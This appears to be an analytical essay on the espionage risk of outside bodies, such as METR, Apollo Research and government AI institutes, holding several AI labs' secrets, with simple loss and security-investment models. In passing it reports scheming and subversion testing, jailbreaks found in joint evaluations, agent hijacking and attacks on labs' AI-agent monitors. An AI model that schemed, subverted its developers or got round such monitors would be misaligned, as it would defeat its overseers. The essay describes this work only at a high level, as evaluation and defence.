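# Compliance intermediaries as espionage targets: the risk of one body holding every AI lab's secrets

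## What is a compliance intermediary, and what do such bodies already know about AI labs?

A compliance intermediary is an outside body that examines AI labs' confidential material and reports whether the labs keep their safety commitments. AI labs, also called frontier developers, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab may promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, to protect it from thieves, or to slow its work when safeguards lag behind. Labs make these promises to the public, to governments and lately to their competitors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all frontier labs to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the companies that supported him.

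An AI lab that slows down while a rival quietly carries on loses its lead, so it will hold back only if it is confident that the rival is holding back too. It cannot inspect the rival itself, because the inspection would reveal the rival's trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's models in the summer of 2025, in what OpenAI called a first-of-its-kind exercise, but each company tested only models that the other had already released. Such tests cannot verify a promise to slow down, which concerns the models that a rival is still training or using internally.

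Publishing everything would not work either. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some of the information behind the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that much of this material needs expert interpretation, and that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework".

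An intermediary can get round the problem by reading the confidential material and publishing only a conclusion. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers' intentions), makes this case and gives a reason for one body to serve many labs. Detecting scheming takes skills that companies do not need for building models, so an outside team can develop those skills once and spread the effort over several developers. Apollo carries out such assessments and so has an interest in the argument, but the economics are plausible. The same economics create concentration risk, the added danger that one breach of a body serving several labs can expose them all.

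Oversight may open a new leak, because spies who fail against a lab may succeed against its examiner. But labs may also use the fear of leaks to keep examiners out or to control what they publish. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers publish, out of concern that the findings could leak trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. The core problem is that the information an examiner needs can't be cleanly separated from the information a spy wants.

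Evaluators also have secrets of their own. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators must protect their held-out tests, since a developer that knows the questions can prepare a model for them. For this reason, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has raised the idea of non-logging guarantees, under which a lab promises not to record the institute's test questions. Someone who broke into an intermediary might therefore find its tests as well as the labs' files.

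### The classes of secret, by the harm their theft would do

Model weights, the numbers learned in training, come first among a lab's secrets. Anyone who copies them has the model. A thief avoids the cost of training and can remove the safeguards, and the lab cannot recall the copy. An examiner can do a lot of work without holding the weights. With black-box access, it sends questions to a model running on the lab's computers and reads the answers. With white-box access, it also studies the model's internal workings, which brings it much closer to the weights.

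Algorithmic secrets rank next. They are the unpublished methods, code and training recipes that let a rival build an equal model more cheaply. They include a model's architecture, which is the design of its neural network. Algorithmic secrets are an attractive target for an insider, a person with legitimate access who takes or passes on material without permission, because an insider can carry an idea out in memory. Weights are harder to take unnoticed because they are large files, and a lab can watch for large files leaving its computer network.

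In November 2026, Anthropic gave a rough idea of how valuable such knowledge is. It had let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California) study how far AI speeds up the company's own research, and then redacted much of METR's report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explaining that naming the exact causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The redactions keep those details from the public, but the people who did the study still have them in their memories and notes, which a spy would target.

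Unfixed security weaknesses may rank even higher, because a thief can use them to steal everything else. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. CAISI's experts first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent itself, the attack succeeded about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. Until a company fixes flaws like these, a thief who obtains the examiner's notes could use them to carry out the attack.

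Training data and compute plans (compute is the computing power a lab uses for its models) show a competitor which approaches a lab expects to succeed and how fast it is moving. They don't include a finished model, but they can help a rival avoid expensive mistakes and help a foreign government judge how far behind it is.

Leaked results from dangerous-capability tests would endanger the public more than the lab. OpenAI had outside teams assess GPT-5 in areas including deception, long autonomous tasks, the feasibility of planning laboratory work, and offensive hacking. A published summary of such tests does little damage, but the working papers could do more. When the American and British institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they found that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, produced answers the model should have withheld, according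 to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The testers therefore knew which prompts had worked. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, considers outside assessors particularly useful in highly specialised or classified areas where a developer may lack the data or expertise. The test material in those areas may itself be hazardous.

Incident records can embarrass a company, feed a lawsuit and, if detailed enough, show an attacker which controls failed. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control across some 80 incidents. Release plans lose their value once announced, but before then they are valuable to competitors and, if the company is preparing to list its shares, to traders.

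### How much an examiner needs to see: the AI Assurance Levels

How much confidential material a body must handle depends on how much certainty its reports are meant to give. By frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues mean that outsiders rigorously check whether what a developer says about safety and security is true, and whether its models and conduct meet the standards that apply. To do this, the auditors need "deep, secure access to non-public information". They propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence an audit can support.

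At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system's properties. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described this as the highest level then reached in practice and recommended it as the starting point for frontier AI generally. METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models gives an idea of the material involved at about this level. The review was based partly on non-public evidence: existing internal documents without redactions, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025).

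Brundage and colleagues set AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At this level, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and judges risks across the whole company instead of one product. The audit therefore covers subjects that an examiner of a single model could ignore, such as how the company uses unreleased models internally, how it protects its information, and how its managers make safety decisions. An AAL-2 auditor would learn a good deal about the lab's defences as well as its models.

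AAL-3 and AAL-4 do not yet exist, and Brundage and colleagues consider them technically and organisationally out of reach for now. As the levels rise, the auditor makes fewer assumptions and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. An AAL-4 auditor must be able to rule out materially significant deception by the company, so it cannot let the company choose the evidence. It has to be able to look wherever it might detect a false statement, including in training records, the allocation of computing power, the model's internals and the recollections of staff. This would give it access to nearly every class of secret described above.

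Greater assurance therefore makes the auditor a more valuable target, unless technical methods can let it check a fact without seeing the material behind it. Brundage and colleagues argue that this risk is no reason to abandon auditing, since companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential acquirers and firms that test their computer security, under carefully controlled terms. That fairly describes business practice but does not show how often it goes wrong, and several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would do some of the auditing.

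### Anthropic's evaluators

Since autumn 2026, the leading form of outside examination has been the embedded evaluator, who works inside a lab and can see some or most of what its employees see. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Reuters reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

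Reuters also described the three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

- Tier one: evaluators carry out narrowly defined investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Tier two: evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
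- Tier three: evaluators have access like that of an employee, with publication rights similar to those of tier two. METR is the only body in it.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* (Kelly, 2026) describes a deal that will place Accenture's AI specialists inside Anthropic to monitor its development practices. Anthropic said in October that its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

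Under Anthropic's rules, which Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) relays in Spanish, staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend), except about customer data, material under lawyer-client privilege, and details of model architecture. A separate rule covers publishing: Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require METR to redact information in narrow, predefined categories. Reuters likewise wrote that architecture would remain "off limits". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, which carries an earlier version of the Reuters story, instead listed "certain model architecture details" among the things METR might have to redact from its publications.

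So METR has no access to architecture by default, and Reuters's later wording is more accurate. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can share architectural details after internal approval if the work justifies it. The article says the default exists because an evaluator may also work for other AI companies. In effect, Anthropic's terms already account for concentration risk by withholding one of the most valuable algorithmic secrets from the body it trusts most.

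What METR has learned from Anthropic outside the embedded programme may be just as sensitive. For its 11-week study of AI-driven research, which McCandlish described as separate work that began well before the programme, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of how Anthropic's models are progressing, and interviews with its researchers. According to The Indian Express, METR learned of three unreleased models, under code names, and when their training runs ended; it also learned enough about computing power to rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's summary on an otherwise weak site, gives a longer list that includes measurements from several stages of training, the compute used in each area of training, and forecasts for future models.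 If that list is accurate, METR has seen much of what a competitor would most like to know about Anthropic's next year.

### OpenAI's assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), assessors receive access to some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include model checkpoints (saved states of a model during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation.

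METR is set to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It can sample checkpoints from that run and read records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitors caught. The two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the monitors.

Apollo Research is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions, and logs of flagged behaviour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence,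 but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Transluce examines OpenAI's own alignment evaluations after training, and what they miss. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will use its own platform to analyse model internals during training. Of the four, Goodfire probably works closest to the weights, although no public account of the agreements describes any assessor taking a copy away. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it resembles a contractor more than an intermediary, but that distinction would not matter to a spy.

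Several safety researchers consider the programme too narrow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

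The critics have the stronger argument about oversight, because people inside a company often know which questions an outsider has failed to ask. But a restricted programme does put less at risk, since an intruder who compromised Apollo's team would reach selected models and records, but not years of internal conversation. The published terms mostly cover whom assessors may talk to and what they may publish, however, and only some of those terms would hinder a thief.

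### Government bodies

The American and British institutes had access to unreleased models well before the embedded programmes of autumn 2026 began. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand the system's architecture early. OpenAI says its work with the two governments has included joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. It named both institutes, METR, Apollo Research and a company called Pattern Labs. The institutes also jointly tested Anthropic's Claude in 2024.

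The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models, has wider formal powers. It can demand technical documentation from any company that offers such models in the EU, and can evaluate the models itself, whether or not the company agrees. The office could therefore come to hold many labs' secrets, but its powers alone don't show how much it already holds.

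| Body | Lab | What it sees or examines | Main known limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Internal systems, on a par with risk-assessment staff; in a separate study, data on unreleased models and training | No customer data or privileged material; no architecture by default | Reuters; Infobae; The Indian Express |
| METR | OpenAI | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement-learning run | One run in the first phase | Mowshowitz |
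| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected unreleased models, training data, intervention records, flagged behaviour | Four months; pre-approved staff contacts | Mowshowitz; NPR |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Alignment evaluations after training | Narrow subject | IT Pro |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals during training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Mowshowitz |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage; less access than METR | Reuters |
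| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Tier one; needs approval to publish | Reuters |
| US CAISI | OpenAI, Anthropic | Early access to models and products; security flaws | Voluntary agreements | OpenAI; FedScoop |
| UK AISI | OpenAI, Anthropic | Unreleased models and their safeguards | Voluntary agreement with OpenAI | OpenAI; FedScoop |
| EU AI Office | Any lab offering general-purpose models in the EU | Documentation and models, on demand | Extent of current holdings unclear | AI Act |

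### Which body comes nearest to holding everything?

No single body holds all the labs' secrets yet. The embedded programmes of October and November 2026 cover two companies, and each assessor sees only part of each company's material.

METR comes nearest. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments, starting with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, and marks most of the later tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships with the developer. xAI has also given METR access. METR knows something about OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences too. In March 2026, it reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. It has also stress-tested OpenAI's monitors.

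The clearest case of one body holding several labs' secrets at once is an exercise that METR ran in early 2026. METR had planned since the previous year to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into a picture of the industry. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). Each also supplied a wide range of non-public information on what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its work was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each participant, the participants approved what it could disclose, and METR then published a joint report. An intelligence service would want the private reports because they put comparable expert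 assessments of competing labs in one place.

An examiner that works with a lab for years also builds up a fuller picture than any single agreement would suggest. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that some of the non-public evidence behind its review of Anthropic came from other collaborations with the company. METR also designed the Frontier Risk Report exercise to be repeated periodically.

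## Does holding several labs' secrets in one place raise the risk?

An intermediary that holds several labs' secrets raises the risk of theft unless its work also makes the labs safer. The increase depends mostly on how much it holds and how hard it is to break into. A small model helps to separate these effects, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates of how often spies succeed against real labs.

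### An illustrative model

Suppose that n labs each face a yearly probability p that a thief breaks in and takes everything of value. A compliance intermediary holds a fraction f of the value of each lab's secrets, and a thief has a yearly probability q of breaking into it. Assume for now that break-ins at different organisations are independent. The unit of loss is the "whole-lab equivalent", which is one lab's entire stock of secrets.

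Without the intermediary, the expected yearly loss across all n labs is np. With it, each lab still loses everything with probability p. A lab that avoids this, with probability 1 − p, has a probability q of losing the fraction f through the intermediary. The expected yearly loss is therefore n[p + fq(1 − p)].

For five labs, with p and q both at 0.1 and f at 0.2, the increases are modest. The expected loss rises from 0.50 to 0.59 whole-lab equivalents a year, or 18%, and the chance that at least one lab loses something rises from 41% to 47%.

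The chance that all five labs lose something in the same year changes far more. Without the intermediary, a thief would have to break into each lab separately, and the probability of all five break-ins succeeding is 0.00001, or once in 100,000 years. With the intermediary, one break-in is enough, and the probability is about 0.1, or once in ten years. Each lab would lose only a fifth of its secrets in such a year, so the total damage would be about the same as if one lab had lost everything. But every participant in a safety agreement would have a reason to stop trusting the intermediary at the same time, and the agreement might collapse.

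The fraction held and the chance of a break-in enter the formula only as a product, fq. Halving the material the body holds therefore reduces the extra loss exactly as much as halving the chance of a break-in. The table shows the effect of different holdings with the other numbers fixed. The last column gives the point at which an attacker would start to prefer the intermediary to a lab.

| Fraction of each lab's secrets held (f) | What the body might keep | Expected yearly loss | Increase | Attacker's threshold (nf) |
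|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Conclusions and a few notes | 0.509 | 2% | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | Private reports, test results, interview records | 0.59 | 18% | 1 |
| 0.5 | Source code, training records, some model checkpoints | 0.725 | 45% | 2.5 |

The formula counts only the harm that an intermediary can do. An examiner may also find weaknesses that a lab then fixes, as METR and the American government's testers have done. If such work cut each lab's yearly chance of a break-in from 0.10 to 0.08, the expected loss with the intermediary would be 0.49, slightly below the original 0.50. An intermediary that holds a fifth of everyone's secrets can therefore offset the risk of its own leaks by making break-ins at the labs about a fifth less likely. But not every examiner looks at security, and one that studies only how models behave would not offset its risk in this way.

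### Which target would an attacker choose?

The probabilities so far have been fixed, but spies choose where to direct their effort. Suppose breaking into one lab takes an attacker C(lab) units of effort, counting money, time and skilled staff, and breaking into the intermediary takes C(body). The lab yields one whole-lab equivalent, so the return on each unit of effort is 1/C(lab). The intermediary yields a fraction f from each of n labs, so the return is nf/C(body). The intermediary is the better target when C(body) is less than nf times C(lab).

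With five labs and f at 0.02, the threshold is 0.1, so an attacker would choose the intermediary only if breaking into it took less than a tenth of the effort of breaking into a lab. If f is 0.2, the threshold is 1, and the intermediary becomes the better target if it is at all easier to break into than a lab. If f is 0.5, the threshold is 2.5, and the intermediary would have to be two and a half times as hard to break into as a lab to avoid being the better target.

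The threshold also rises with the number of clients. If a body holds a fifth of each client lab's secrets, it must be as hard to break into as a lab when it has five clients, and twice as hard when it has ten.

There is some evidence that attackers weigh targets this way. Baksy and Caratelli (2026), in *Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium*, model attackers who balance the larger prize at a big company against its stronger defences. They predict that attacks fall most heavily on mid-sized firms, because small firms are not worth the trouble and the largest are hard to break into. In one of their datasets, which covers incidents that US organisations reported between 2010 and 2022, the share of incidents at organisations with 101 to 1,000 employees rose from about 16% to nearly 36%.

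An intermediary would be an unusual case in Baksy and Caratelli's model because its security budget depends on its own size, while the value of its holdings depends on the size of its clients. It could have a small organisation's defences but hold secrets more valuable to an attacker than those of most big companies. But Baksy and Caratelli caution that organisations report attacks very unevenly, and their evidence is mostly about crime. In another dataset they use, about 89% of attacks on private American firms from 2014 to 2023 had a financial motive. A foreign intelligence service has different aims from extortionists and more patience. Spies probably also prefer valuable, poorly defended targets, but the figures may not apply to them.

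### What happens when the assumptions change

If attackers can move their effort between targets, p and q are no longer fixed. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) adds this kind of diversion to an earlier economic model of security spending. Suppose here that the intermediary is half as hard to break into as a lab, and that attackers move a fifth of their effort to it. Each lab's yearly risk falls from 0.10 to 0.08, and the intermediary's rises from 0.1 to 0.3. With f at 0.2, the expected loss rises from 0.59 to 0.68. Each lab's security team would meanwhile see fewer attacks and might conclude that things were improving.

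Attackers also act on what they believe the body holds. A spy who thinks it keeps source code, when it keeps only conclusions, may waste effort on it that would have done more damage at a lab. Holding little therefore won't reliably keep intruders away, and the body would still need ordinary defences.

Break-ins are not independent either. Labs share many suppliers and much of their software, so one flaw can expose several of them. Suppose a shared flaw exposes all five labs once in 50 years. The chance that all five lose something in the same year is then about 2% without an intermediary and about 12% with one. This increase is sixfold rather than ten-thousandfold because the larger figure depends largely on the assumption that break-ins at different labs are independent.

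A connection between the intermediary and the labs can raise the risk. If a thief used the intermediary's notes on unfixed security weaknesses to double the chance of breaking into each lab that year, from 0.1 to 0.2, the expected loss would rise from 0.59 to 0.63. The fraction f does not include this damage because it covers only what the intermediary itself holds.

The timing of security measures also matters. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) models attacks as a Hawkes process, in which each attack temporarily makes further attacks more likely. In its simulations, spending that responds to these clusters does better than constant spending. An intermediary could apply the same idea cheaply by suspending transfers and deleting what it no longer needs when a client reports an intrusion. Its own risk is probably higher than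 the yearly average at that point.

The value of the holdings is harder to estimate than any of these probabilities. The model adds up the labs' secrets as if they were all different, but labs hire each other's staff, read the same research and often arrive at similar methods. If half of what a thief takes from each additional lab duplicates the first lab's files, five labs' files are worth three times as much as one lab's, and the threshold at f = 0.2 falls from 1 to 0.6. For a thief who wants only one leading AI model, the other labs' files may add nothing, in which case the threshold falls to 0.2. Such a thief would nearly always do better attacking the leading lab directly.

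An intelligence service that wants to know which country or company is ahead, on the other hand, may value a set of comparable reports such as METR's more than the same reports taken separately. Suppose the comparison is worth an extra 0.2 of a whole lab. The threshold rises only from 1 to 1.2 at f = 0.2, but it triples from 0.1 to 0.3 at f = 0.02. So a body that has deleted nearly all its raw material may still be an attractive target for its conclusions, which it can't delete so easily because it exists to produce them.

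### Why the body may spend too little on protection

An intermediary could in principle address all this by buying enough security to stay above the attacker's threshold, but most of the loss from a break-in would fall on other people.

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives a simple model of how much an organisation should spend to protect its information. The information's vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the organisation adds no further protection. Spending an amount z reduces that probability to S(z, v). If L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attacks, the expected net benefit of the spending is [v − S(z, v)]L − z. The organisation should therefore keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss.

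Gordon and Loeb set three conditions on S. Information that is perfectly safe stays safe whatever the organisation spends. If the organisation spends nothing, the vulnerability stays at v. Each further dollar reduces the risk, but by less than the dollar before. They examine two families of functions that meet these conditions, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how productive the spending is. For both families, they prove that the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the organisation would expect if it spent nothing.

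Gordon and Loeb's analysis does not establish 37% as a limit for an intermediary. They assume an organisation that is indifferent to risk and has no fixed costs for new protection, and they leave open whether the limit holds for other functions. They exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. They also say they have not modelled one investment that protects several sets of information with correlated risks, which is an intermediary's situation.

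Their more basic result is that the best level of spending rises with L, for any function that meets the three conditions. So it matters a great deal whose loss the body counts. Suppose the first family of functions applies, with β at 1 and α at 1 per million dollars, and the expected loss to everyone, including the labs and the public, is $100 million without extra protection. The best level of spending is then $9 million, which cuts the chance of a successful attack by 90%. If the body looks after its own interests and bears only 4% of the loss, it will spend $1 million and cut the chance by half, and if it bears only 1%, it will spend nothing.

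| Share of the loss that falls on the body | Its best spending | Expected loss to everyone that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 million | $10 million |
| 4% | $1 million | $50 million |
| 1% | Nothing | $100 million |

Real examiners have better motives than this. A serious leak could put an intermediary out of business, since nobody would give it confidential material again, and people who join a safety nonprofit presumably care about harm to the public. But an organisation can't lose more than it is worth, and a small nonprofit is worth far less than the secrets of several AI companies. Even an intermediary that took other people's losses fully into account might not have $9 million to spend.

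The problem is worse when clients can't judge how secure an organisation is. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues, 2022) models firms that guard clients' money or data. An attacker first chooses whether to harm mainly the firms or their clients, then the firms set their security and fees, and then the clients decide which firms to use. When clients can't observe security, firms gain nothing by paying for it, so the attacker chooses an attack that mainly harms clients. Stealing labs' secrets from their examiner would be an attack of this kind.

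In that model, either a high enough public minimum standard or making firms liable for all their clients' losses corrects the underspending. Paid security ratings help only partly. AI labs are better placed than ordinary bank customers because they are few and employ security specialists who can inspect an examiner before handing anything over. Giving evaluators the lab's own hardware, as Anthropic does with METR, protects material that stays inside the lab. It does less to protect what the evaluators write up elsewhere or learn from other clients.

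Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares systems whose safety depends on everyone's total effort, on the best single effort, or on the weakest. A file held in two places is a weakest-link case if the attacker can find the less protected copy. In Varian's model of that case, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how safe the system is. A lab might gain $100 million from keeping a file secret and its examiner $4 million. If protection costs them the same, the examiner's choice determines the level of protection for both.

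According to Varian's equations, the lab should then reduce its effort to the examiner's level, since anything more would be wasted. A real lab would not do that, because it has other secrets that the examiner never receives, but its extra spending would no longer protect the copied files. Varian also finds that in the weakest-link case, participants with the same costs and benefits do not underspend, however many of them there are. Underspending here comes from the gap between what the labs and the examiner stand to lose. A rule that shifted more of the loss to the examiner, or required it to meet a set standard of care, would narrow that gap.

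Varian briefly adds an attacker at the end of the paper. The outcome depends on each side's cost of effort relative to what it stands to lose or gain. If this ratio is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to keep it away. If it is lower for the attacker, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps pressing. A poor organisation guarding files of great value to a rich state is likely to be in the second position unless someone else pays for its defence.

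### What wiretapping shows about access for overseers

Engineers had a similar argument about government access to encrypted messages. Police forces wanted technology companies to design their systems so that investigators with a warrant could read any message. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a report by 15 computer scientists and security experts, warned that such access would "create concentrated targets that could attract bad actors". Someone would have to keep the keys that unlocked the data, and anyone who stole them could read everything the police could.

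Abelson and colleagues' report gives several precedents. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people used the lawful-access features of a Vodafone telephone switch in Greece to eavesdrop on 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister. Insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006. Chinese agents broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which of their own people the Americans were watching. The report also cites the theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, where many agencies lost data because they all relied on one insecure institution.

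In a later and larger case, hackers linked to China broke into several American telephone companies, as the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, confirmed in November 2024. The hackers stole call records, got into the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that at least nine companies were breached and that the group, known as Salt Typhoon, reached the systems that handle wiretap requests. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act requires American telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. According to EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, the law also forbids interception without lawful authority.

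The Salt Typhoon intrusions confirm the warning that an intruder can use access built for an overseer. They are weaker evidence that putting everything in one place is dangerous, because the hackers broke into many companies and found a wiretap system inside each. Those systems may not have been the main target, since Fortune (2024) reported that officials thought the hackers wanted wide access to Americans' information.

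An intrusion at the FBI in early 2026 is closer to the case of an intermediary, because the bureau collects surveillance data in one place. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that on 17 February the bureau began investigating unusual activity in a system that held records of whom surveillance targets had contacted, but not what they had said. The intruders got in through a third party, and people familiar with the case said the breach exposed targets' phone numbers. Press reports linked the attack to China, but Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed the link. A foreign service could use the numbers alone to work out which of its agents to withdraw. Similarly, an examiner's questions about a lab could be useful to a spy who never saw the answers.

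An AI examiner can avoid some of the weaknesses that Abelson and colleagues criticised in proposals to give police access to encrypted messages. Police wanted fast, secret access to any message, so the holders of the decryption keys could not keep them offline or divide them among several people. An examiner usually works openly, on selected material, over weeks, so it can keep its most sensitive files off the internet and require two people to open them. It can also delete records as it goes. The police proposals required someone to preserve the means of reading old messages, and Abelson and colleagues point out that giving investigators access to a year of past data puts that whole year of data at risk.

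Embedded evaluators are closer to the wiretap case because they have standing access to a lab's systems. An intruder who takes over an evaluator's account can read whatever that account can open, even if the evaluator has never copied a file. The fraction f in the model therefore has to include everything the evaluator can open as well as everything it stores. Deleting stored files would not reduce the part of f that comes from access, but closing accounts when an investigation ends would.

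### Are the labs easier targets already?

One may object that an intermediary adds almost nothing to the risk. Labs have far more employees, suppliers and connected systems than a small intermediary, and a spy who can recruit an engineer or break into a lab's network has little need for the intermediary's notes.

The model supports this objection when labs are weak. If each lab faces a 50% yearly chance of losing everything, the expected yearly loss without an intermediary is 2.5 labs' worth of secrets. An intermediary with f at 0.2 and q at 0.1 raises it by 2%, to 2.55. Weak labs would also make the intermediary a less attractive target, because attackers could more easily rob the labs directly.

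But the argument weakens as the labs improve. If each lab cuts its yearly risk to 2%, the expected loss without the intermediary falls to 0.10, and adding the same intermediary almost doubles it, to 0.198. The argument is also a weak answer to the worry that all the labs could lose secrets at once. Even if each lab's yearly risk is 50%, the intermediary raises the chance that all five lose something in the same year from about 3% to about 13%.

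An intermediary that holds a fifth of the secrets of each of five labs therefore needs to be at least as hard to break into as the labs are. That minimum rises whenever the labs improve their own defences, so the intermediary has to keep reviewing its security.

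## Who would want the material, and by what routes could they get it?

A foreign intelligence service probably has the most to gain from an intermediary's files, but rival developers, criminals and the body's own staff could also profit from them. Outsiders could get the files through people who already have access. In the closest historical cases, secrets leaked through employees, advisers and hidden owners. Governments can also use the law to demand the files.

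### What each taker would want

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists the likely attackers for each risk of letting outsiders examine AI models. The paper, written for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, draws on discussions with 39 experts. It names states and competitors as the main suspects for the theft of a working model, and adds criminals and insiders for the theft of enough knowledge to build a similar one. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their nearest real example of a leak through outside examiners dates from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

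Private reports that let an intelligence service compare several labs, such as METR's, would probably stay useful for months, until new models changed which lab was ahead. Knowledge of a security flaw is useful only until the lab fixes it. Personal details about engineers stay useful longest, because a spy can use them years later to recruit or blackmail someone. A hostile service might also want to alter an examiner's findings to make it look as if a lab had broken promises it had kept.

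A rival developer would gain most from training recipes and records of failed experiments, which keep their value until somebody publishes or rediscovers the same ideas. Companies have more to fear from courts than foreign spies do, so they are more likely to hire someone who knows the secrets than to steal files. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, describes OpenAI and Apple's legal fight over claims that departing staff took confidential files, and xAI's lawsuit against an engineer who had moved to OpenAI.

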